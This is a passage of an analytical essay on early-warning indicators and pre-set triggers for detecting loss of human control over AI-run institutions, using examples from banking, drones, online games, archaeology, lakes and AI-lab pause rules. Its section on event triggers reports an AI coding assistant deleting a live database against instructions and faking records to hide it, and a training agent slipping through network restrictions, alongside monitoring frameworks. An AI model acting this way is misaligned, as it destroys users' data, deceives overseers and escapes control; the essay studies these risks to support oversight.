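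The gap has a better record than the indicators of slowing. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements tested it on banking crises in 34 countries between 1960 and 1999. With an alarm level of 4 points, it gave warning of nearly 80 per cent of the crises and raised a false alarm in just under a fifth of the other years. Because crises are rare, most alarms would still be false. If a crisis began in three years out of a hundred, about one alarm in eight would be followed by a crisis. The researchers also chose the alarm level using the same past crises on which they tested it.

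Critics object that the trend used to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap is uncertain when regulators need it. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the US Federal Reserve, showed in 2011 that later data could change the estimated US gap by as much as the gap itself. Defenders reply that the estimate available at the time predicts crises, even if later data change the trend. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina also objected in 2011 that debt changes more slowly than GDP, so the gap can rise in a recession simply because GDP has fallen. A regulator who followed the gap mechanically might then require banks to hold more capital just when they need to keep lending. A long boom also raises the trend, which can keep the gap negative for years and hide a new build-up of debt.

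The guidance also tells regulators to use their judgement, and they have often departed from the formula. Hong Kong, where the gap was large, raised its buffer in steps to the full 2.5 per cent by 2019. But the United Kingdom decided in 2017 to raise its buffer to 1 per cent although its gap was far below zero, and Canada kept its buffer at zero when its gap was above 10 points in 2016, though it later introduced a separate buffer for its largest banks. Since 2022 the Basel Committee has also supported regulators who require a positive buffer in normal times, so that they have something to release if a shock comes without a warning from the gap.

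The credit gap measures a build-up of pressure, not how fast the banking system recovers from disturbances. It therefore does not need an equilibrium or a tipping point, which makes the approach attractive for AI-run systems. A regulator could compare AI's share of a bank's decisions with that share's long-term trend and require more trained staff when the share grew unusually fast. But the trend in the Basel formula adapts to steady growth. If the bank handed another 2 per cent of its lending decisions to AI every year, the gap would stay at zero until AI made all of them.

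## Tests on drones, online groups and past societies

The closest evidence for AI-run systems comes from machines that steer themselves and from groups of people who defend or abandon something they built together. Drone tests gave the most exact results, an online game provided the most transitions, and archaeology supplied the only cases in which whole societies changed.

### Drones with damaged propellers

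A trimmed propeller blade makes a drone vibrate. The controller, the software that sets each rotor's speed, responds to some of the vibration as if it were movement, and its corrections make the drone vibrate more. In *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (2026), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues report the final results of the drone experiments mentioned at the start. Their drone regularly shot upwards out of control with 30 per cent of a blade missing, and occasionally did so during demanding manoeuvres with 15 per cent missing.

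The team flew the drone 50 times undamaged, 105 times with 10 per cent of one blade missing and 92 times with 15 per cent missing, for about a minute each time. The drone hovered or followed a set course, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. The researchers removed the trend from the rotor speeds, calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of 0.6 seconds, and took the median for each rotor on each flight. Because they chose the window length to centre the undamaged drone's values on about 0.5, the level means little by itself, and the useful measure is the difference between damaged and undamaged flights.

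They measure this difference by the probability of superiority, the chance that a random value from the damaged drone is higher than a random value from the undamaged one. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference. The last column of the table gives the hit rate that corresponds to this probability, assuming both sets of values follow bell curves of equal width.

| Blade missing | Typical rise in autocorrelation | Probability of superiority | Estimated hit rate if 10% of undamaged values set off an alarm |
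|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.59 | 17% |
| 15% | 0.027 | 0.76 | 39% |

With 10 per cent of a blade missing, the weakness hardly showed in the drone's flight path, but the autocorrelation was higher on average. The middle half of the values for the undamaged drone spanned about 0.024, four times the typical rise, so the autocorrelation of most single flights with this damage would also have looked normal.

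The result for 10 per cent damage is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The 95 per cent interval for the probability of superiority runs from 0.54 to 0.63, but it treats the four rotors on each flight as independent. If the values for all four always rose and fell together, the interval would be twice as wide and would reach down to 0.50, the level expected by chance. The result for 15 per cent damage would still be clearly different from chance.

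Other features of the data probably make the indicator look weaker than it is. Most of the rise was in the damaged rotor, but the researchers counted all four because in practice nobody would know which one was damaged. They also analysed only flights that did not end in a crash. In van Beers and colleagues' list of flights from an earlier version, demanding manoeuvres made up 20 per cent of the undamaged flights but only 8 per cent of those with 15 per cent damage. Autocorrelation was highest during such manoeuvres, so the most dangerous moments are underrepresented.

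The indicator also detected weaknesses that nobody had introduced. Damage to a rear rotor raised the autocorrelation more than damage to a front one, most likely because the battery sat at the back and made the rear rotors work harder. One motor ran 5°C warmer than the others. A second drone, which had a human pilot and relied less on the sensors that vibration disturbs, could hover with 55 per cent of a blade missing. The threshold therefore depends on both the machine and its controller. Similarly, two benefits agencies with the same software could lose control at different levels of automation if one had more experienced caseworkers.

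Van Beers and colleagues point out that a drone may already be close to instability when engineers record its "healthy" flights, and could then lose control before the autocorrelation rose noticeably. An agency that began measuring after its best caseworkers had left would have the same problem. The indicator also does not show what caused a rise. Wind could raise the autocorrelation about as much as moderate damage did, although 15 per cent damage stood out even in wind.

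### Forecasting a crash

In a follow-up study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (July 2026), van Beers, Solanki and colleagues tried to forecast individual failures. They analysed recordings of 91 losses of control on four drones with intact propellers. In 83 of them, the drone had received a command to spin at up to five and a half turns a second. At that speed the motors respond too late to the controller's corrections, so the corrections amplify the drone's wobble. The researchers counted control as lost once the drone tilted by more than 90 degrees.

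Their program compares recent autocorrelations with two reference sets, one from normal flights and one from moments when drones lost control. Let s be the similarity to the second set, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 1 − s is the similarity to normal flight. Let p be the median of the recent autocorrelations. The danger score is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − s))

If p is 0.8 and s is 0.7, the score is 0.90, just above the alarm level of 0.88 that the researchers set for one of the drones. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior probability using new evidence. But it uses p, the current autocorrelation, as the prior, which should reflect how often drones lose control. The score can therefore rank moments by danger, but a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of a crash.

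To estimate the time left, the program calculates the score over windows of different lengths. As a drone becomes unstable, the shorter windows fill with abnormal values first. Suppose a window of 300 measurements sets off an alarm, and an alarm from a window of 750 would mark the loss of control. The program then predicts that control will be lost after 450 more measurements, or 0.9 seconds at 500 measurements a second. It shortens this forecast if a window of intermediate length sets off an alarm sooner than predicted.

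| Drone | Losses of control detected | False alarms on normal flights |
|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
| CineGo | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
| SuperKnight5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| DamselFly | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |
| All four | 90 of 91 | 5 of 31 |

In the remaining case, the program raised the alarm too early, before the dangerous spin had begun. The best of four neural networks made this mistake on six of the same drone's 49 flights. The program also did better than a simple tilt alarm could have. On the CineGo, it warned, on average, before the drone had tilted 40 degrees, while tilts of more than 70 degrees were routine in normal flights.

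The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the hit rate. The program gave false alarms on five of 31 normal flights, or 16 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 34 per cent. On the SuperKnight5, it warned on all five flights, so a device that always sounded an alarm would have done just as well. One of those five warnings was a false alarm, but it coincided with rotor oscillations of a kind that often led to a loss of control, so the warning may have been correct even though the drone did not crash.

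The most encouraging result for AI-run systems is that the program hardly needed data from crashes, since no agency could collect dozens of examples of losing control before setting an alarm. For the CineGo, the researchers replaced the second reference set with the theoretical assumption that autocorrelation lies between 0.9 and 1 when control is lost. The program again detected all 34 events with two false alarms, only slightly later than before. However, the researchers had chosen other settings, such as the window lengths, by trying many combinations. Users must also know roughly how fast a loss of control develops, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody knows this for a benefits agency.

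The forecasts of the remaining time were rough. On the DataCan75 they averaged 0.44 seconds, long enough for its controller to make about 1,760 adjustments, but their errors typically varied by about half a second. On the SuperKnight5 they were wrong by about three seconds on average. The researchers tested the program only on recordings, so it has not yet prevented a crash. They also excluded collisions and sudden faults, in which a drone does not approach instability gradually. The port whose dispatchers all leave within a few weeks would be a similarly sudden case.

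### When people are the controller

In the propeller experiments, the machine was damaged and the controller stayed intact. In an AI-run institution, the software may work well while the people who are supposed to correct it lose the skill, time or authority to do so. The follow-up study shows that a controller can also cause the problem, but its controllers corrected too strongly and too late, whereas caseworkers who are losing control correct too little.

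Suppose that an agency's caseworkers correct errors at the rate k, so that its error rate y follows the standard equation dy/dt = −ky + σξ(t), and the size of the correction is k times y. With σ = 0.1, let k fall from 2 to 0.5. The standard deviation of the error rate doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, but that of the corrections halves from 0.1 to 0.05. A drone's controller makes larger corrections as a blade wears down, whereas the caseworkers' corrections get smaller as k falls. An agency that copied the drone method and watched only the size of the corrections could mistake the loss of control for a calm period.

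Autocorrelation is a better guide here. If the agency takes measurements every 0.5 units of time, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78 for both errors and corrections. But it is a useful guide only if automatic checks do not compensate for the missing caseworkers.

Institutions can also overcorrect. Suppose the agency refuses 10 percentage points more claims than it should, and managers adjust the software every month to remove the whole gap. With current figures, one adjustment would close the gap. With figures that are a month old, the gap would go from 10 to 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and back to 10, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. If the managers remove only a fraction c of the gap each time, the swings die away, but more slowly as c approaches 1.

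Adding random disturbances to this example gives the monthly figures a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1/(1 + c), which falls from 0.67 to 0.53 as c rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the variance triples. Before using autocorrelation as an alarm, an agency would need to know whether its managers are more likely to do too little or too much.

Drones also produce far more data than institutions. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.527 takes about 8,200 measurements in each of two windows, according to the formula for its standard error. A drone that records 500 measurements a second fills each window in 16 seconds. An agency with weekly figures would need almost 160 years, so it can hope to detect only much larger changes. Engineers can also trim another blade and repeat the experiment the next day, and the controller, unlike human staff, does not get tired, forget its skills or leave.

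The drone results should therefore apply best to infrastructure where software rapidly corrects a physical process. Van Beers and colleagues suggest aircraft, reactors and self-driving cars, but they tested only drones.

### Drawings on a shared canvas

In the online game r/place, people provided the restoring feedback. Anyone with an account on the website Reddit could recolour one pixel of a shared canvas, usually once every five minutes. Over three and a half days in 2022, 10.4 million participants made 160 million changes. Groups worked together to create about 10,900 drawings, such as a chessboard and a Star Wars poster. Rival groups painted over them, and defenders repainted the damaged pixels, much as caseworkers reverse wrong decisions.

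Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, tried to predict when a drawing was about to be overrun. They counted a transition when more than 35 per cent of a drawing's pixels differed from their usual colours over the previous three hours and this share was six times its recent average. Defenders later restored some of these drawings, so not every transition was the lasting shift that defines a tipping point.

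The researchers trained a program on 24 variables, including the number of active users, the complexity of the image and how long attacked pixels stayed changed. The program combined many simple decision rules and used up to seven hours of each drawing's history. They trained it on 80 per cent of the drawings and tested it on the rest. When a transition was less than 20 minutes away, the program gave a warning in half the cases, with a false-positive rate of 3.6 per cent. It scored 0.835 for transitions within 20 minutes and 0.698 for those within six hours, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It clearly outperformed the standard indicators, the best of which was the trend in variance.

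A false-positive rate of 3.6 per cent would still be too high for many uses. The program makes a new prediction every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so a stable drawing would receive about ten false warnings a day. The program performed worse when the researchers made it wait after each warning before giving another. Its 20-minute warnings were no better than chance for 27 per cent of transitions, and its one-hour warnings were no better than chance for 41 per cent.

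An early version of the program learned to treat stability itself as a warning, because the definition of a transition required a drawing to be stable beforehand. The researchers fixed this by including only moments that followed a stable period, whether or not a transition came next. The same problem could arise when training a program to predict loss of human control. If "loss of control" is defined as a sudden collapse in overrides after a steady year, the program may learn to treat every steady year as a warning.

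Recovery slowed before some transitions and sped up before others. Attacks often lasted longer shortly before a drawing was overrun, as critical slowing down predicts, but somewhat earlier, defenders often repaired damage slightly faster than usual. Falmagne and colleagues reproduce both patterns in a simple model in which moderate damage attracts more defenders but severe damage makes them give up. In the model, recovery slows before the drawing is overrun if the defence gradually weakens. If the attacks intensify instead, recovery speeds up until the defenders can no longer keep pace.

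The same could happen in the benefits agency. If faulty updates became more frequent, caseworkers might work overtime and correct errors faster than before, until they were exhausted and gave up. A rule that treated fast correction as proof of control would then give no warning in the last months before the collapse. Tracking overtime hours and the number of faulty updates would help distinguish this from real improvement.

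The program did almost as well when the researchers trained it on the 2022 event and tested it on the 2023 event. The two events differed in canvas size, number of colours and bot activity, so the warnings did not depend on the details of one event. But both events were versions of the same game, and people made most of the changes to the canvas. In 2023, about 4 per cent of those changes bypassed the normal interface, which is a sign of bots.

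The training data would be the hardest part to reproduce. The program learned from thousands of drawings, many of which were overrun. A government would have to use smaller failures, such as branches whose backlog suddenly doubled, and these may not resemble a permanent loss of control.

### Societies already known to have changed

Wood from old buildings provides a yearly record of how Pueblo societies in the American Southwest changed between about AD 500 and 1300. Tree rings show when people felled each tree, so the number felled each year is a rough measure of construction. After periods of growth, construction repeatedly declined, and people changed where they settled and how they built houses and made pottery. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) looked for warning signals before five such transformations.

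The researchers treat an established way of life as a stable state because elites who benefit from it defend it, people are reluctant to abandon what they have invested in, and most conform to the majority. As violence or food shortages make the old ways less attractive, unrest after a bad harvest should take longer to fade. The researchers had no record of people's attitudes, so they assumed construction would partly reflect those attitudes.

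The autocorrelation of tree felling rose before four of the five transformations. The researchers compared the results with 1,000 randomised series and estimate that chance would produce such a set of rises 0.4 per cent of the time. Poor harvests alone do not explain the transformations, because some equally bad or worse years had passed without one. Signs of violence also increased towards the end of several periods.

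The exception was the most drastic change, in the late thirteenth century, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region after a severe downturn in the climate. Autocorrelation and variance showed no clear trend beforehand. The record for this period is short, so noise may have hidden the signal. Alternatively, a shock may have ended a society that was not becoming less stable.

Tree counts could also produce a false signal if archaeologists recover more trees from later years. Suppose they recover about 10 trees a year from the start of a period and 100 a year from its end. Real felling varies by 20 per cent around its trend, with an autocorrelation of 0.6 throughout. Chance also affects how many trees survive and are found, which adds a variance equal to the average count. At 10 trees a year, the variance is 4 from real changes and 10 from chance, so the recorded autocorrelation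 is 0.6 × 4/14, or 0.17. At 100 trees a year, the variances are 400 and 100, so the recorded autocorrelation rises to 0.48, even though the society is as stable as before.

Scheffer and colleagues looked for signals in the phases when construction was growing, which is when this effect would occur. Their randomised series have the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations as the real data, but they do not reproduce the effect of a growing count.

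Evidence from Europe is older and less exact. Farming began spreading there about 8,000 years ago, and populations grew quickly and then collapsed, according to the University of Maryland's *New Research By Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs*. Researchers estimate population sizes from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. *Early warning signals of demographic collapse detected in a meta-database* (Downey and Haas, 2017) reports signs of declining resilience in seven of nine cases.

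A news report, *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), says the researchers also looked for signals first and then used them to predict whether a community had collapsed, with remarkably accurate results. But their earlier research had established a general pattern of boom and bust, and if every community in a sample collapsed, a rule that always predicted collapse would be right every time.

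All these studies began with transformations that archaeologists already knew about, which risks the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) did the same with the build-up to two transformations in the American Southwest. A fairer test would include societies that grew for just as long without transforming.

In the Pueblo theory, vested interests, past investment and conformity stabilised the old way of life, and they can stabilise dependence on AI in the same way. Suppose the benefits agency's software fails for a day, and within an hour of its repair every caseworker is again approving whatever it recommends. The agency would score very well on an indicator of resilience because it returned to normal quickly, even though its normal state is one in which people no longer check the software.

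## Setting a trigger that fires before the point of no return

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a specified action when an indicator passes a specified level. In the imaginary benefits agency, the action might be to return some decisions to caseworkers. Whether a signal justifies the action depends on how rare losses of control are, what drawbacks the action has and whether it can still take effect in time.

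### What a warning is worth when transitions are rare

Suppose that 1,000 agencies use the same indicator, and that 20 of them (2 per cent) would lose human control within a year if nobody acted. Suppose also that the indicator matches the best one in the laboratory tests on predators, with a hit rate of 65 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Then 13 of the 20 agencies in danger receive a warning, and so do 98 of the 980 stable ones. Only 13 of the 111 warnings are correct, so an agency that receives one has about a 12 per cent chance of losing control. With the rates from the online game (50 and 3.6 per cent), the chance is about 22 per cent.

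These figures are illustrative. The error rates come from the laboratory, and nobody has measured them for such an indicator on an AI-run system. The figure of 2 per cent of agencies losing control each year is an assumption. If it were 10 per cent, the same error rates would give a chance of 42 per cent.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after a warning = odds before it × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

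A chance of 2 per cent means odds of 1 to 49. A warning multiplies these odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 6.5 for the laboratory rates and 13.9 for the game's. The multiplier would have to be 49 for a warning to mean an even chance, so an indicator with a hit rate of 65 per cent would need a false-alarm rate of 1.3 per cent. For monthly plankton records from natural lakes, the combined indicator had a hit rate of 62 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 51 per cent. At those rates, a warning would raise the chance only from 2 to 2.4 per cent.

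The 12 per cent figure is very uncertain. The chance that a warning is correct could be anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent, because the laboratory's false-alarm rate has a wide confidence interval. False alarms also accumulate, so with weekly checks, a rate of 10 per cent for every 20 measurements becomes about 24 per cent a year. If the hit rate stayed the same, the chance that a warning is correct would then be about 5 per cent.

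The absence of a warning is informative too. Among the 889 agencies without one, seven lose control, or 0.8 per cent.

### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the chance of losing control without action, q the chance that the action would prevent the loss, L the damage from the loss and C the cost of acting. On average, acting saves pqL, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (qL)

If returning a fifth of decisions to caseworkers for a year costs $1 million and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing a loss of control that would cost $20 million, the agency should act when p is above 10 per cent. That would justify acting on the laboratory-based warning, where p is just high enough at 12 per cent, but not on the lake-based warning, where p is 2.4 per cent.

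The formula also shows when monitoring is pointless. If the action works half the time and the indicator has the laboratory error rates, the agency should ignore a warning when the loss is less than about 17 times the cost of acting. When the loss is more than about 250 times the cost, the agency should act even without a warning, because a 0.8 per cent chance of the loss is too high. The indicator can change the decision only between these limits. With the error rates from natural lakes, the range shrinks to 83 to 128 times the cost.

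Permanent loss of control over a country's courts or power grid could easily exceed the upper limit. In that case, people should restrict delegation from the start instead of waiting for a signal. Warnings are more useful for losses that are serious but limited, and for choosing when to take the more expensive precautions.

The chance q that action works also falls with time. A warning that arrives after the last experienced caseworker has retired may be correct but not justify the planned action, because the action would no longer work.

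### A time budget

After an agency starts to weaken, people must detect the decline, confirm it, decide what to do and restore control before the agency loses it. The warning comes only after detection has used up part of this time, so the lead time has to cover the other three steps. The durations below are invented, except for the first, which follows from the earlier estimate that detecting a halved recovery rate takes 104 measurements in each window.

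| Step | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The agency collects 104 weekly measurements after the decline | 24 |
| Confirm | Auditors run three monthly drills | 3 |
| Decide | Managers and ministers agree on a response | 1 |
| Restore | The agency hires and trains caseworkers | 12 |
| Total | | 40 |

Suppose the agency would lose control three years after it began to weaken. The warning would come 12 months before the loss, but the remaining steps take 16 months, so the new caseworkers would be ready four months too late. Agreeing on the response beforehand would save only one month, while keeping trained people in reserve could save most of a year.

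Slow measurement is also a problem because the theory requires conditions to change slowly. Fifty monthly observations take over four years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If this pace continued, time horizons would double about 14 times in fifty months, a 15,000-fold increase. An agency that kept adopting the newest models would then be changing too quickly to meet the theory's requirement.

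Measuring more often helps less than one might expect. When measurements are close together, the standard error of the estimated recovery rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is about

√(2 / N)

Here N is the length of the record divided by the recovery time, and a standard error of 20 per cent requires an N of 50. If the agency takes two weeks to recover, it needs about 100 weeks of data however often it measures, and METR's trend implies six doublings in that time. For a machine that recovers in one second, less than a minute of data is enough. Statistical triggers therefore suit fast automatic systems better than slow institutions.

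The agency could slow the change in its own conditions, because these depend on the software it has installed and the share of claims it hands over to it, not on the best model in the world. It could keep the software and the share constant while it collects data, although a bank that did this might lose business to less cautious rivals.

### Remedies that work quickly and slowly

*Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) investigates whether early-warning indicators leave enough time to prevent a shift. It models a lake in which either large fish-eating fish or their smaller, plankton-eating prey can dominate. The smaller fish also eat the young of the larger ones. The lake can tip if anglers catch too many large fish, or if building on the shore removes fallen trees and other places where the young hide.

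Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that if angling caused the shift, managers could still prevent a permanent change by cutting the catch ten years after the shift had begun. If shoreline building caused it, they had to start restoring the shore at least 45 years before the shift, because managers can stop fishing quickly but can restore the shore only gradually.

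The indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun. Stopping the fishing at that point could still avert the shift, but restoring the shore would have had to start decades earlier. Even with a fast remedy, managers would have to act very quickly once the indicators rose, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010).

*Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) examines managers' delays in a model of a lake polluted by phosphorus. In the fast response, managers start at once and eliminate the pollution within two years, while in the slow response they wait ten years and then take another 50 to halve it. When the phosphorus came from factory pipes, even the slow response prevented a shift if it began 30 years ahead. When it came from farmland, the fast response had to begin at least 35 years ahead and the slow one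 at least 70, because the soil kept releasing phosphorus long after farmers stopped adding it.

The farmland case would require an extremely sensitive indicator. The lake shifts when its sediment starts returning phosphorus to the water, but 22 years before the shift this process was running at only 1 per cent of its maximum rate. A warning 35 years ahead would have to detect an even lower rate. Even when managers acted too late to prevent the shift, the lake recovered sooner if they had acted earlier.

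The benefits agency can suspend automatic refusals within a day, but it then needs experienced caseworkers to examine the suspended claims, and rebuilding a team of them takes years. Keeping a reserve of people who regularly decide claims without AI would let the agency act on a warning that would otherwise come too late.

### A trigger that worked in a lake

In 2015 ecologists tested a real trigger in Peter Lake, where the earlier experiment had added predatory fish. Pace and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings*, gradually added nutrients to the lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, a group that includes toxic algae. They decided in advance how far the resilience indicators could rise before they would stop adding nutrients. They also monitored one lake without added nutrients and another that they kept enriching.

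The researchers added phosphorus and nitrogen daily from 1 June and stopped on 29 June, when the indicators passed the limits. Algal pigments, oxygen and pH then fell rapidly to levels similar to those in the lake without added nutrients. A large bloom formed in the lake they continued to enrich. Pace told the University of Virginia that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom (Samarrai, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, 2017).

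Several conditions helped the rule succeed. The researchers knew that added nutrients were pushing the lake towards a bloom, and they could stop adding them in a day. Sensors recorded the algae every five minutes, and the unenriched lake showed what the weather alone would do. Nobody lost money when the nutrients stopped, whereas farmers whose fertiliser runs into a lake would have reason to dispute the warning. An agency that depends on AI to pay its claimants would have a similar reason, since stopping the AI would disrupt payments.

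The experiment does not show how much the indicators contributed. The algae might have declined just as quickly if the researchers had stopped on a fixed date or a week after the warning, but they tested neither alternative. Pace and colleagues consider it safer to prevent excessive nutrient inputs. For the agency, the equivalent would be a permanent limit on the share of claims that software decides alone.

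Other experiments suggest that the lead time is hard to plan around. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports six whole-lake experiments, five of which produced blooms. Warnings came between 1 and 61 days beforehand. A manager who needed two weeks to reduce the nutrients would have had enough time in only some cases.

The best indicator also varied between experiments. Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019), in *Time scale of resilience loss*, found that autocorrelation in Peter Lake rose sharply relative to the unenriched lake in 2015, both in measurements taken minutes apart and in measurements combined over longer intervals. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* found that in another whole-lake experiment, autocorrelation gave little or no warning, but the standard deviation of most variables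 rose before the bloom.

Batt and colleagues argue that a warning system loses authority if analysts can reach different recommendations from the same data. The agency should therefore decide in advance both the system's settings and what happens if two indicators disagree.

### Triggers based on events

People can act when something specific goes wrong, rather than look for a statistical trend. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a system for this in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They adapt "indications and warning", a method intelligence agencies use to track serious threats. An indicator is a type of behaviour that could signal a loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources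 without permission. The evidence determines which of five severity levels applies, above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
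| 5 | Fundamental failure of control mechanisms, with harm on a large scale |

The levels are easy to communicate, but one incident can fit two of them. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, then created over 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. This fits Level 2 because it was an isolated incident in real use. But it also fits Level 4, which includes concealment, measurable harm and the three indicators that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues connect with the incident (deception, self-preservation and scheming). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

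The framework does not require a particular action at each level, so it is not yet a trigger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues plan to publish measures for reducing the risk. They acknowledge that by Level 4 such systems may already be in large-scale use, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. Their indicators concern AI systems that depart from what people authorised, so the level could remain at zero if the benefits agency's software did exactly what its managers asked while the caseworkers lost their skills.

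In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule that fixes in advance how staff must respond to alerts about its models. Its monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. Staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

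On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers learned of it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done further security tests (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026).

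Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

This kind of trigger doesn't need a long record or an estimate of a recovery rate, and staff can check an alert against what the agent actually did. But it fires only after something has gone wrong in a way the monitoring can detect. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to another model, built for long tasks, after seeing new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company could then design tests for those failures only because the first ones had been survivable.

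The September pause was also easier than stopping an AI-run system would be, because a benefits agency or a power grid cannot stop for 11 days. The pause affected OpenAI's internal development, while ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as usual.

A decision not to pause also depends on the quality of the monitoring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and cited a 186-page risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"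 and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's doubt is about the hit rate. In the example of 1,000 agencies, the absence of a warning lowers the chance of losing control from 2 to 0.8 per cent if the hit rate is 65 per cent, but only to 1.8 per cent if the hit rate is 20 per cent. Anyone who continues because there was no warning needs evidence that the method would have produced one if the danger were real. Planting faults, as the agency does in its drills, is one way to get that evidence.

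### A two-stage rule

The agency could take minor steps on a weak signal and require stronger evidence for more disruptive ones. In the following sketch, the agency runs more drills and conducts a review when it detects the statistical signal, and it must reduce delegation if drills fail. The numbers are only examples.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The autocorrelation or variance of the backlog passes a fixed level | Correcting the planted fault takes more than 28 days in two of three drills |
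| Required action | Outside auditors run extra drills and review staffing, and the agency hands no further decisions to AI | The agency returns a fifth of automatic decisions to caseworkers within 30 days |
| End of the action | Three successful drills in a row | Six months of successful drills |

The auditors should also run routine drills when there is no statistical signal, because an indicator with a 65 per cent hit rate misses about a third of real declines. If an agency fails these drills, Stage 2 should begin immediately. A cancelled drill should count as a failure, or managers could avoid the trigger by cancelling drills.

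Combining the stages reduces false alarms but misses more real declines. Suppose drills detect 80 per cent of the agencies that would lose control within a year and wrongly fail 5 per cent of stable ones. These rates are invented. The table shows what would happen among the 1,000 agencies, 20 of which are in danger, if the errors of the two methods were independent.

| What leads to a reduction in delegation | Agencies in danger that must act | Stable agencies that must act | Chance that an agency that must act is in danger |
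|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical signal alone | 13 | 98 | 12% |
| Drills alone | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Signal followed by failed drills | 10 | 5 | 68% |

If these figures were right, drills alone would work better than the signal alone. The agency would need the statistical stage only if frequent drills were too expensive or disruptive to run everywhere. Requiring both would spare almost all the stable agencies but miss half of those in danger. The choice between the last two rows depends on the cost formula. When a loss of control would be very harmful, 44 more needless restrictions may be justified if they save up to six more agencies.

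The level that starts Stage 2 should depend on the harm it is meant to prevent. Biggs and colleagues recommend research into critical levels of an indicator rather than into ways to detect changes in it. The agency could choose 28 days because many claimants could not pay their rent after a month without benefits. This reason holds whether or not the agency has a tipping point.

A trigger level that adjusts to recent data can hide a slow decline. Contamin and Ellison tested an alarm that went off when a jump in an indicator was much larger than the previous 20 jumps. Each new jump that did not set off the alarm became part of the comparison, so steadily growing jumps would have raised the trigger level too. The bank capital rule has the same weakness. The agency should keep the 28-day limit fixed and require a public explanation for any change.

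### When the response requires the control that people are losing

The main objection to such a rule is that people need some control over a system to respond to losing it. An agency that fails its drills because it has too few skilled caseworkers cannot simply give those caseworkers a fifth of its decisions. Its managers may no longer understand the software well enough to restrict it safely. Ministers may also refuse to act, because claimants would wait longer and the delays would be more visible than the damage from continuing. All these obstacles are greater when the warning comes late.

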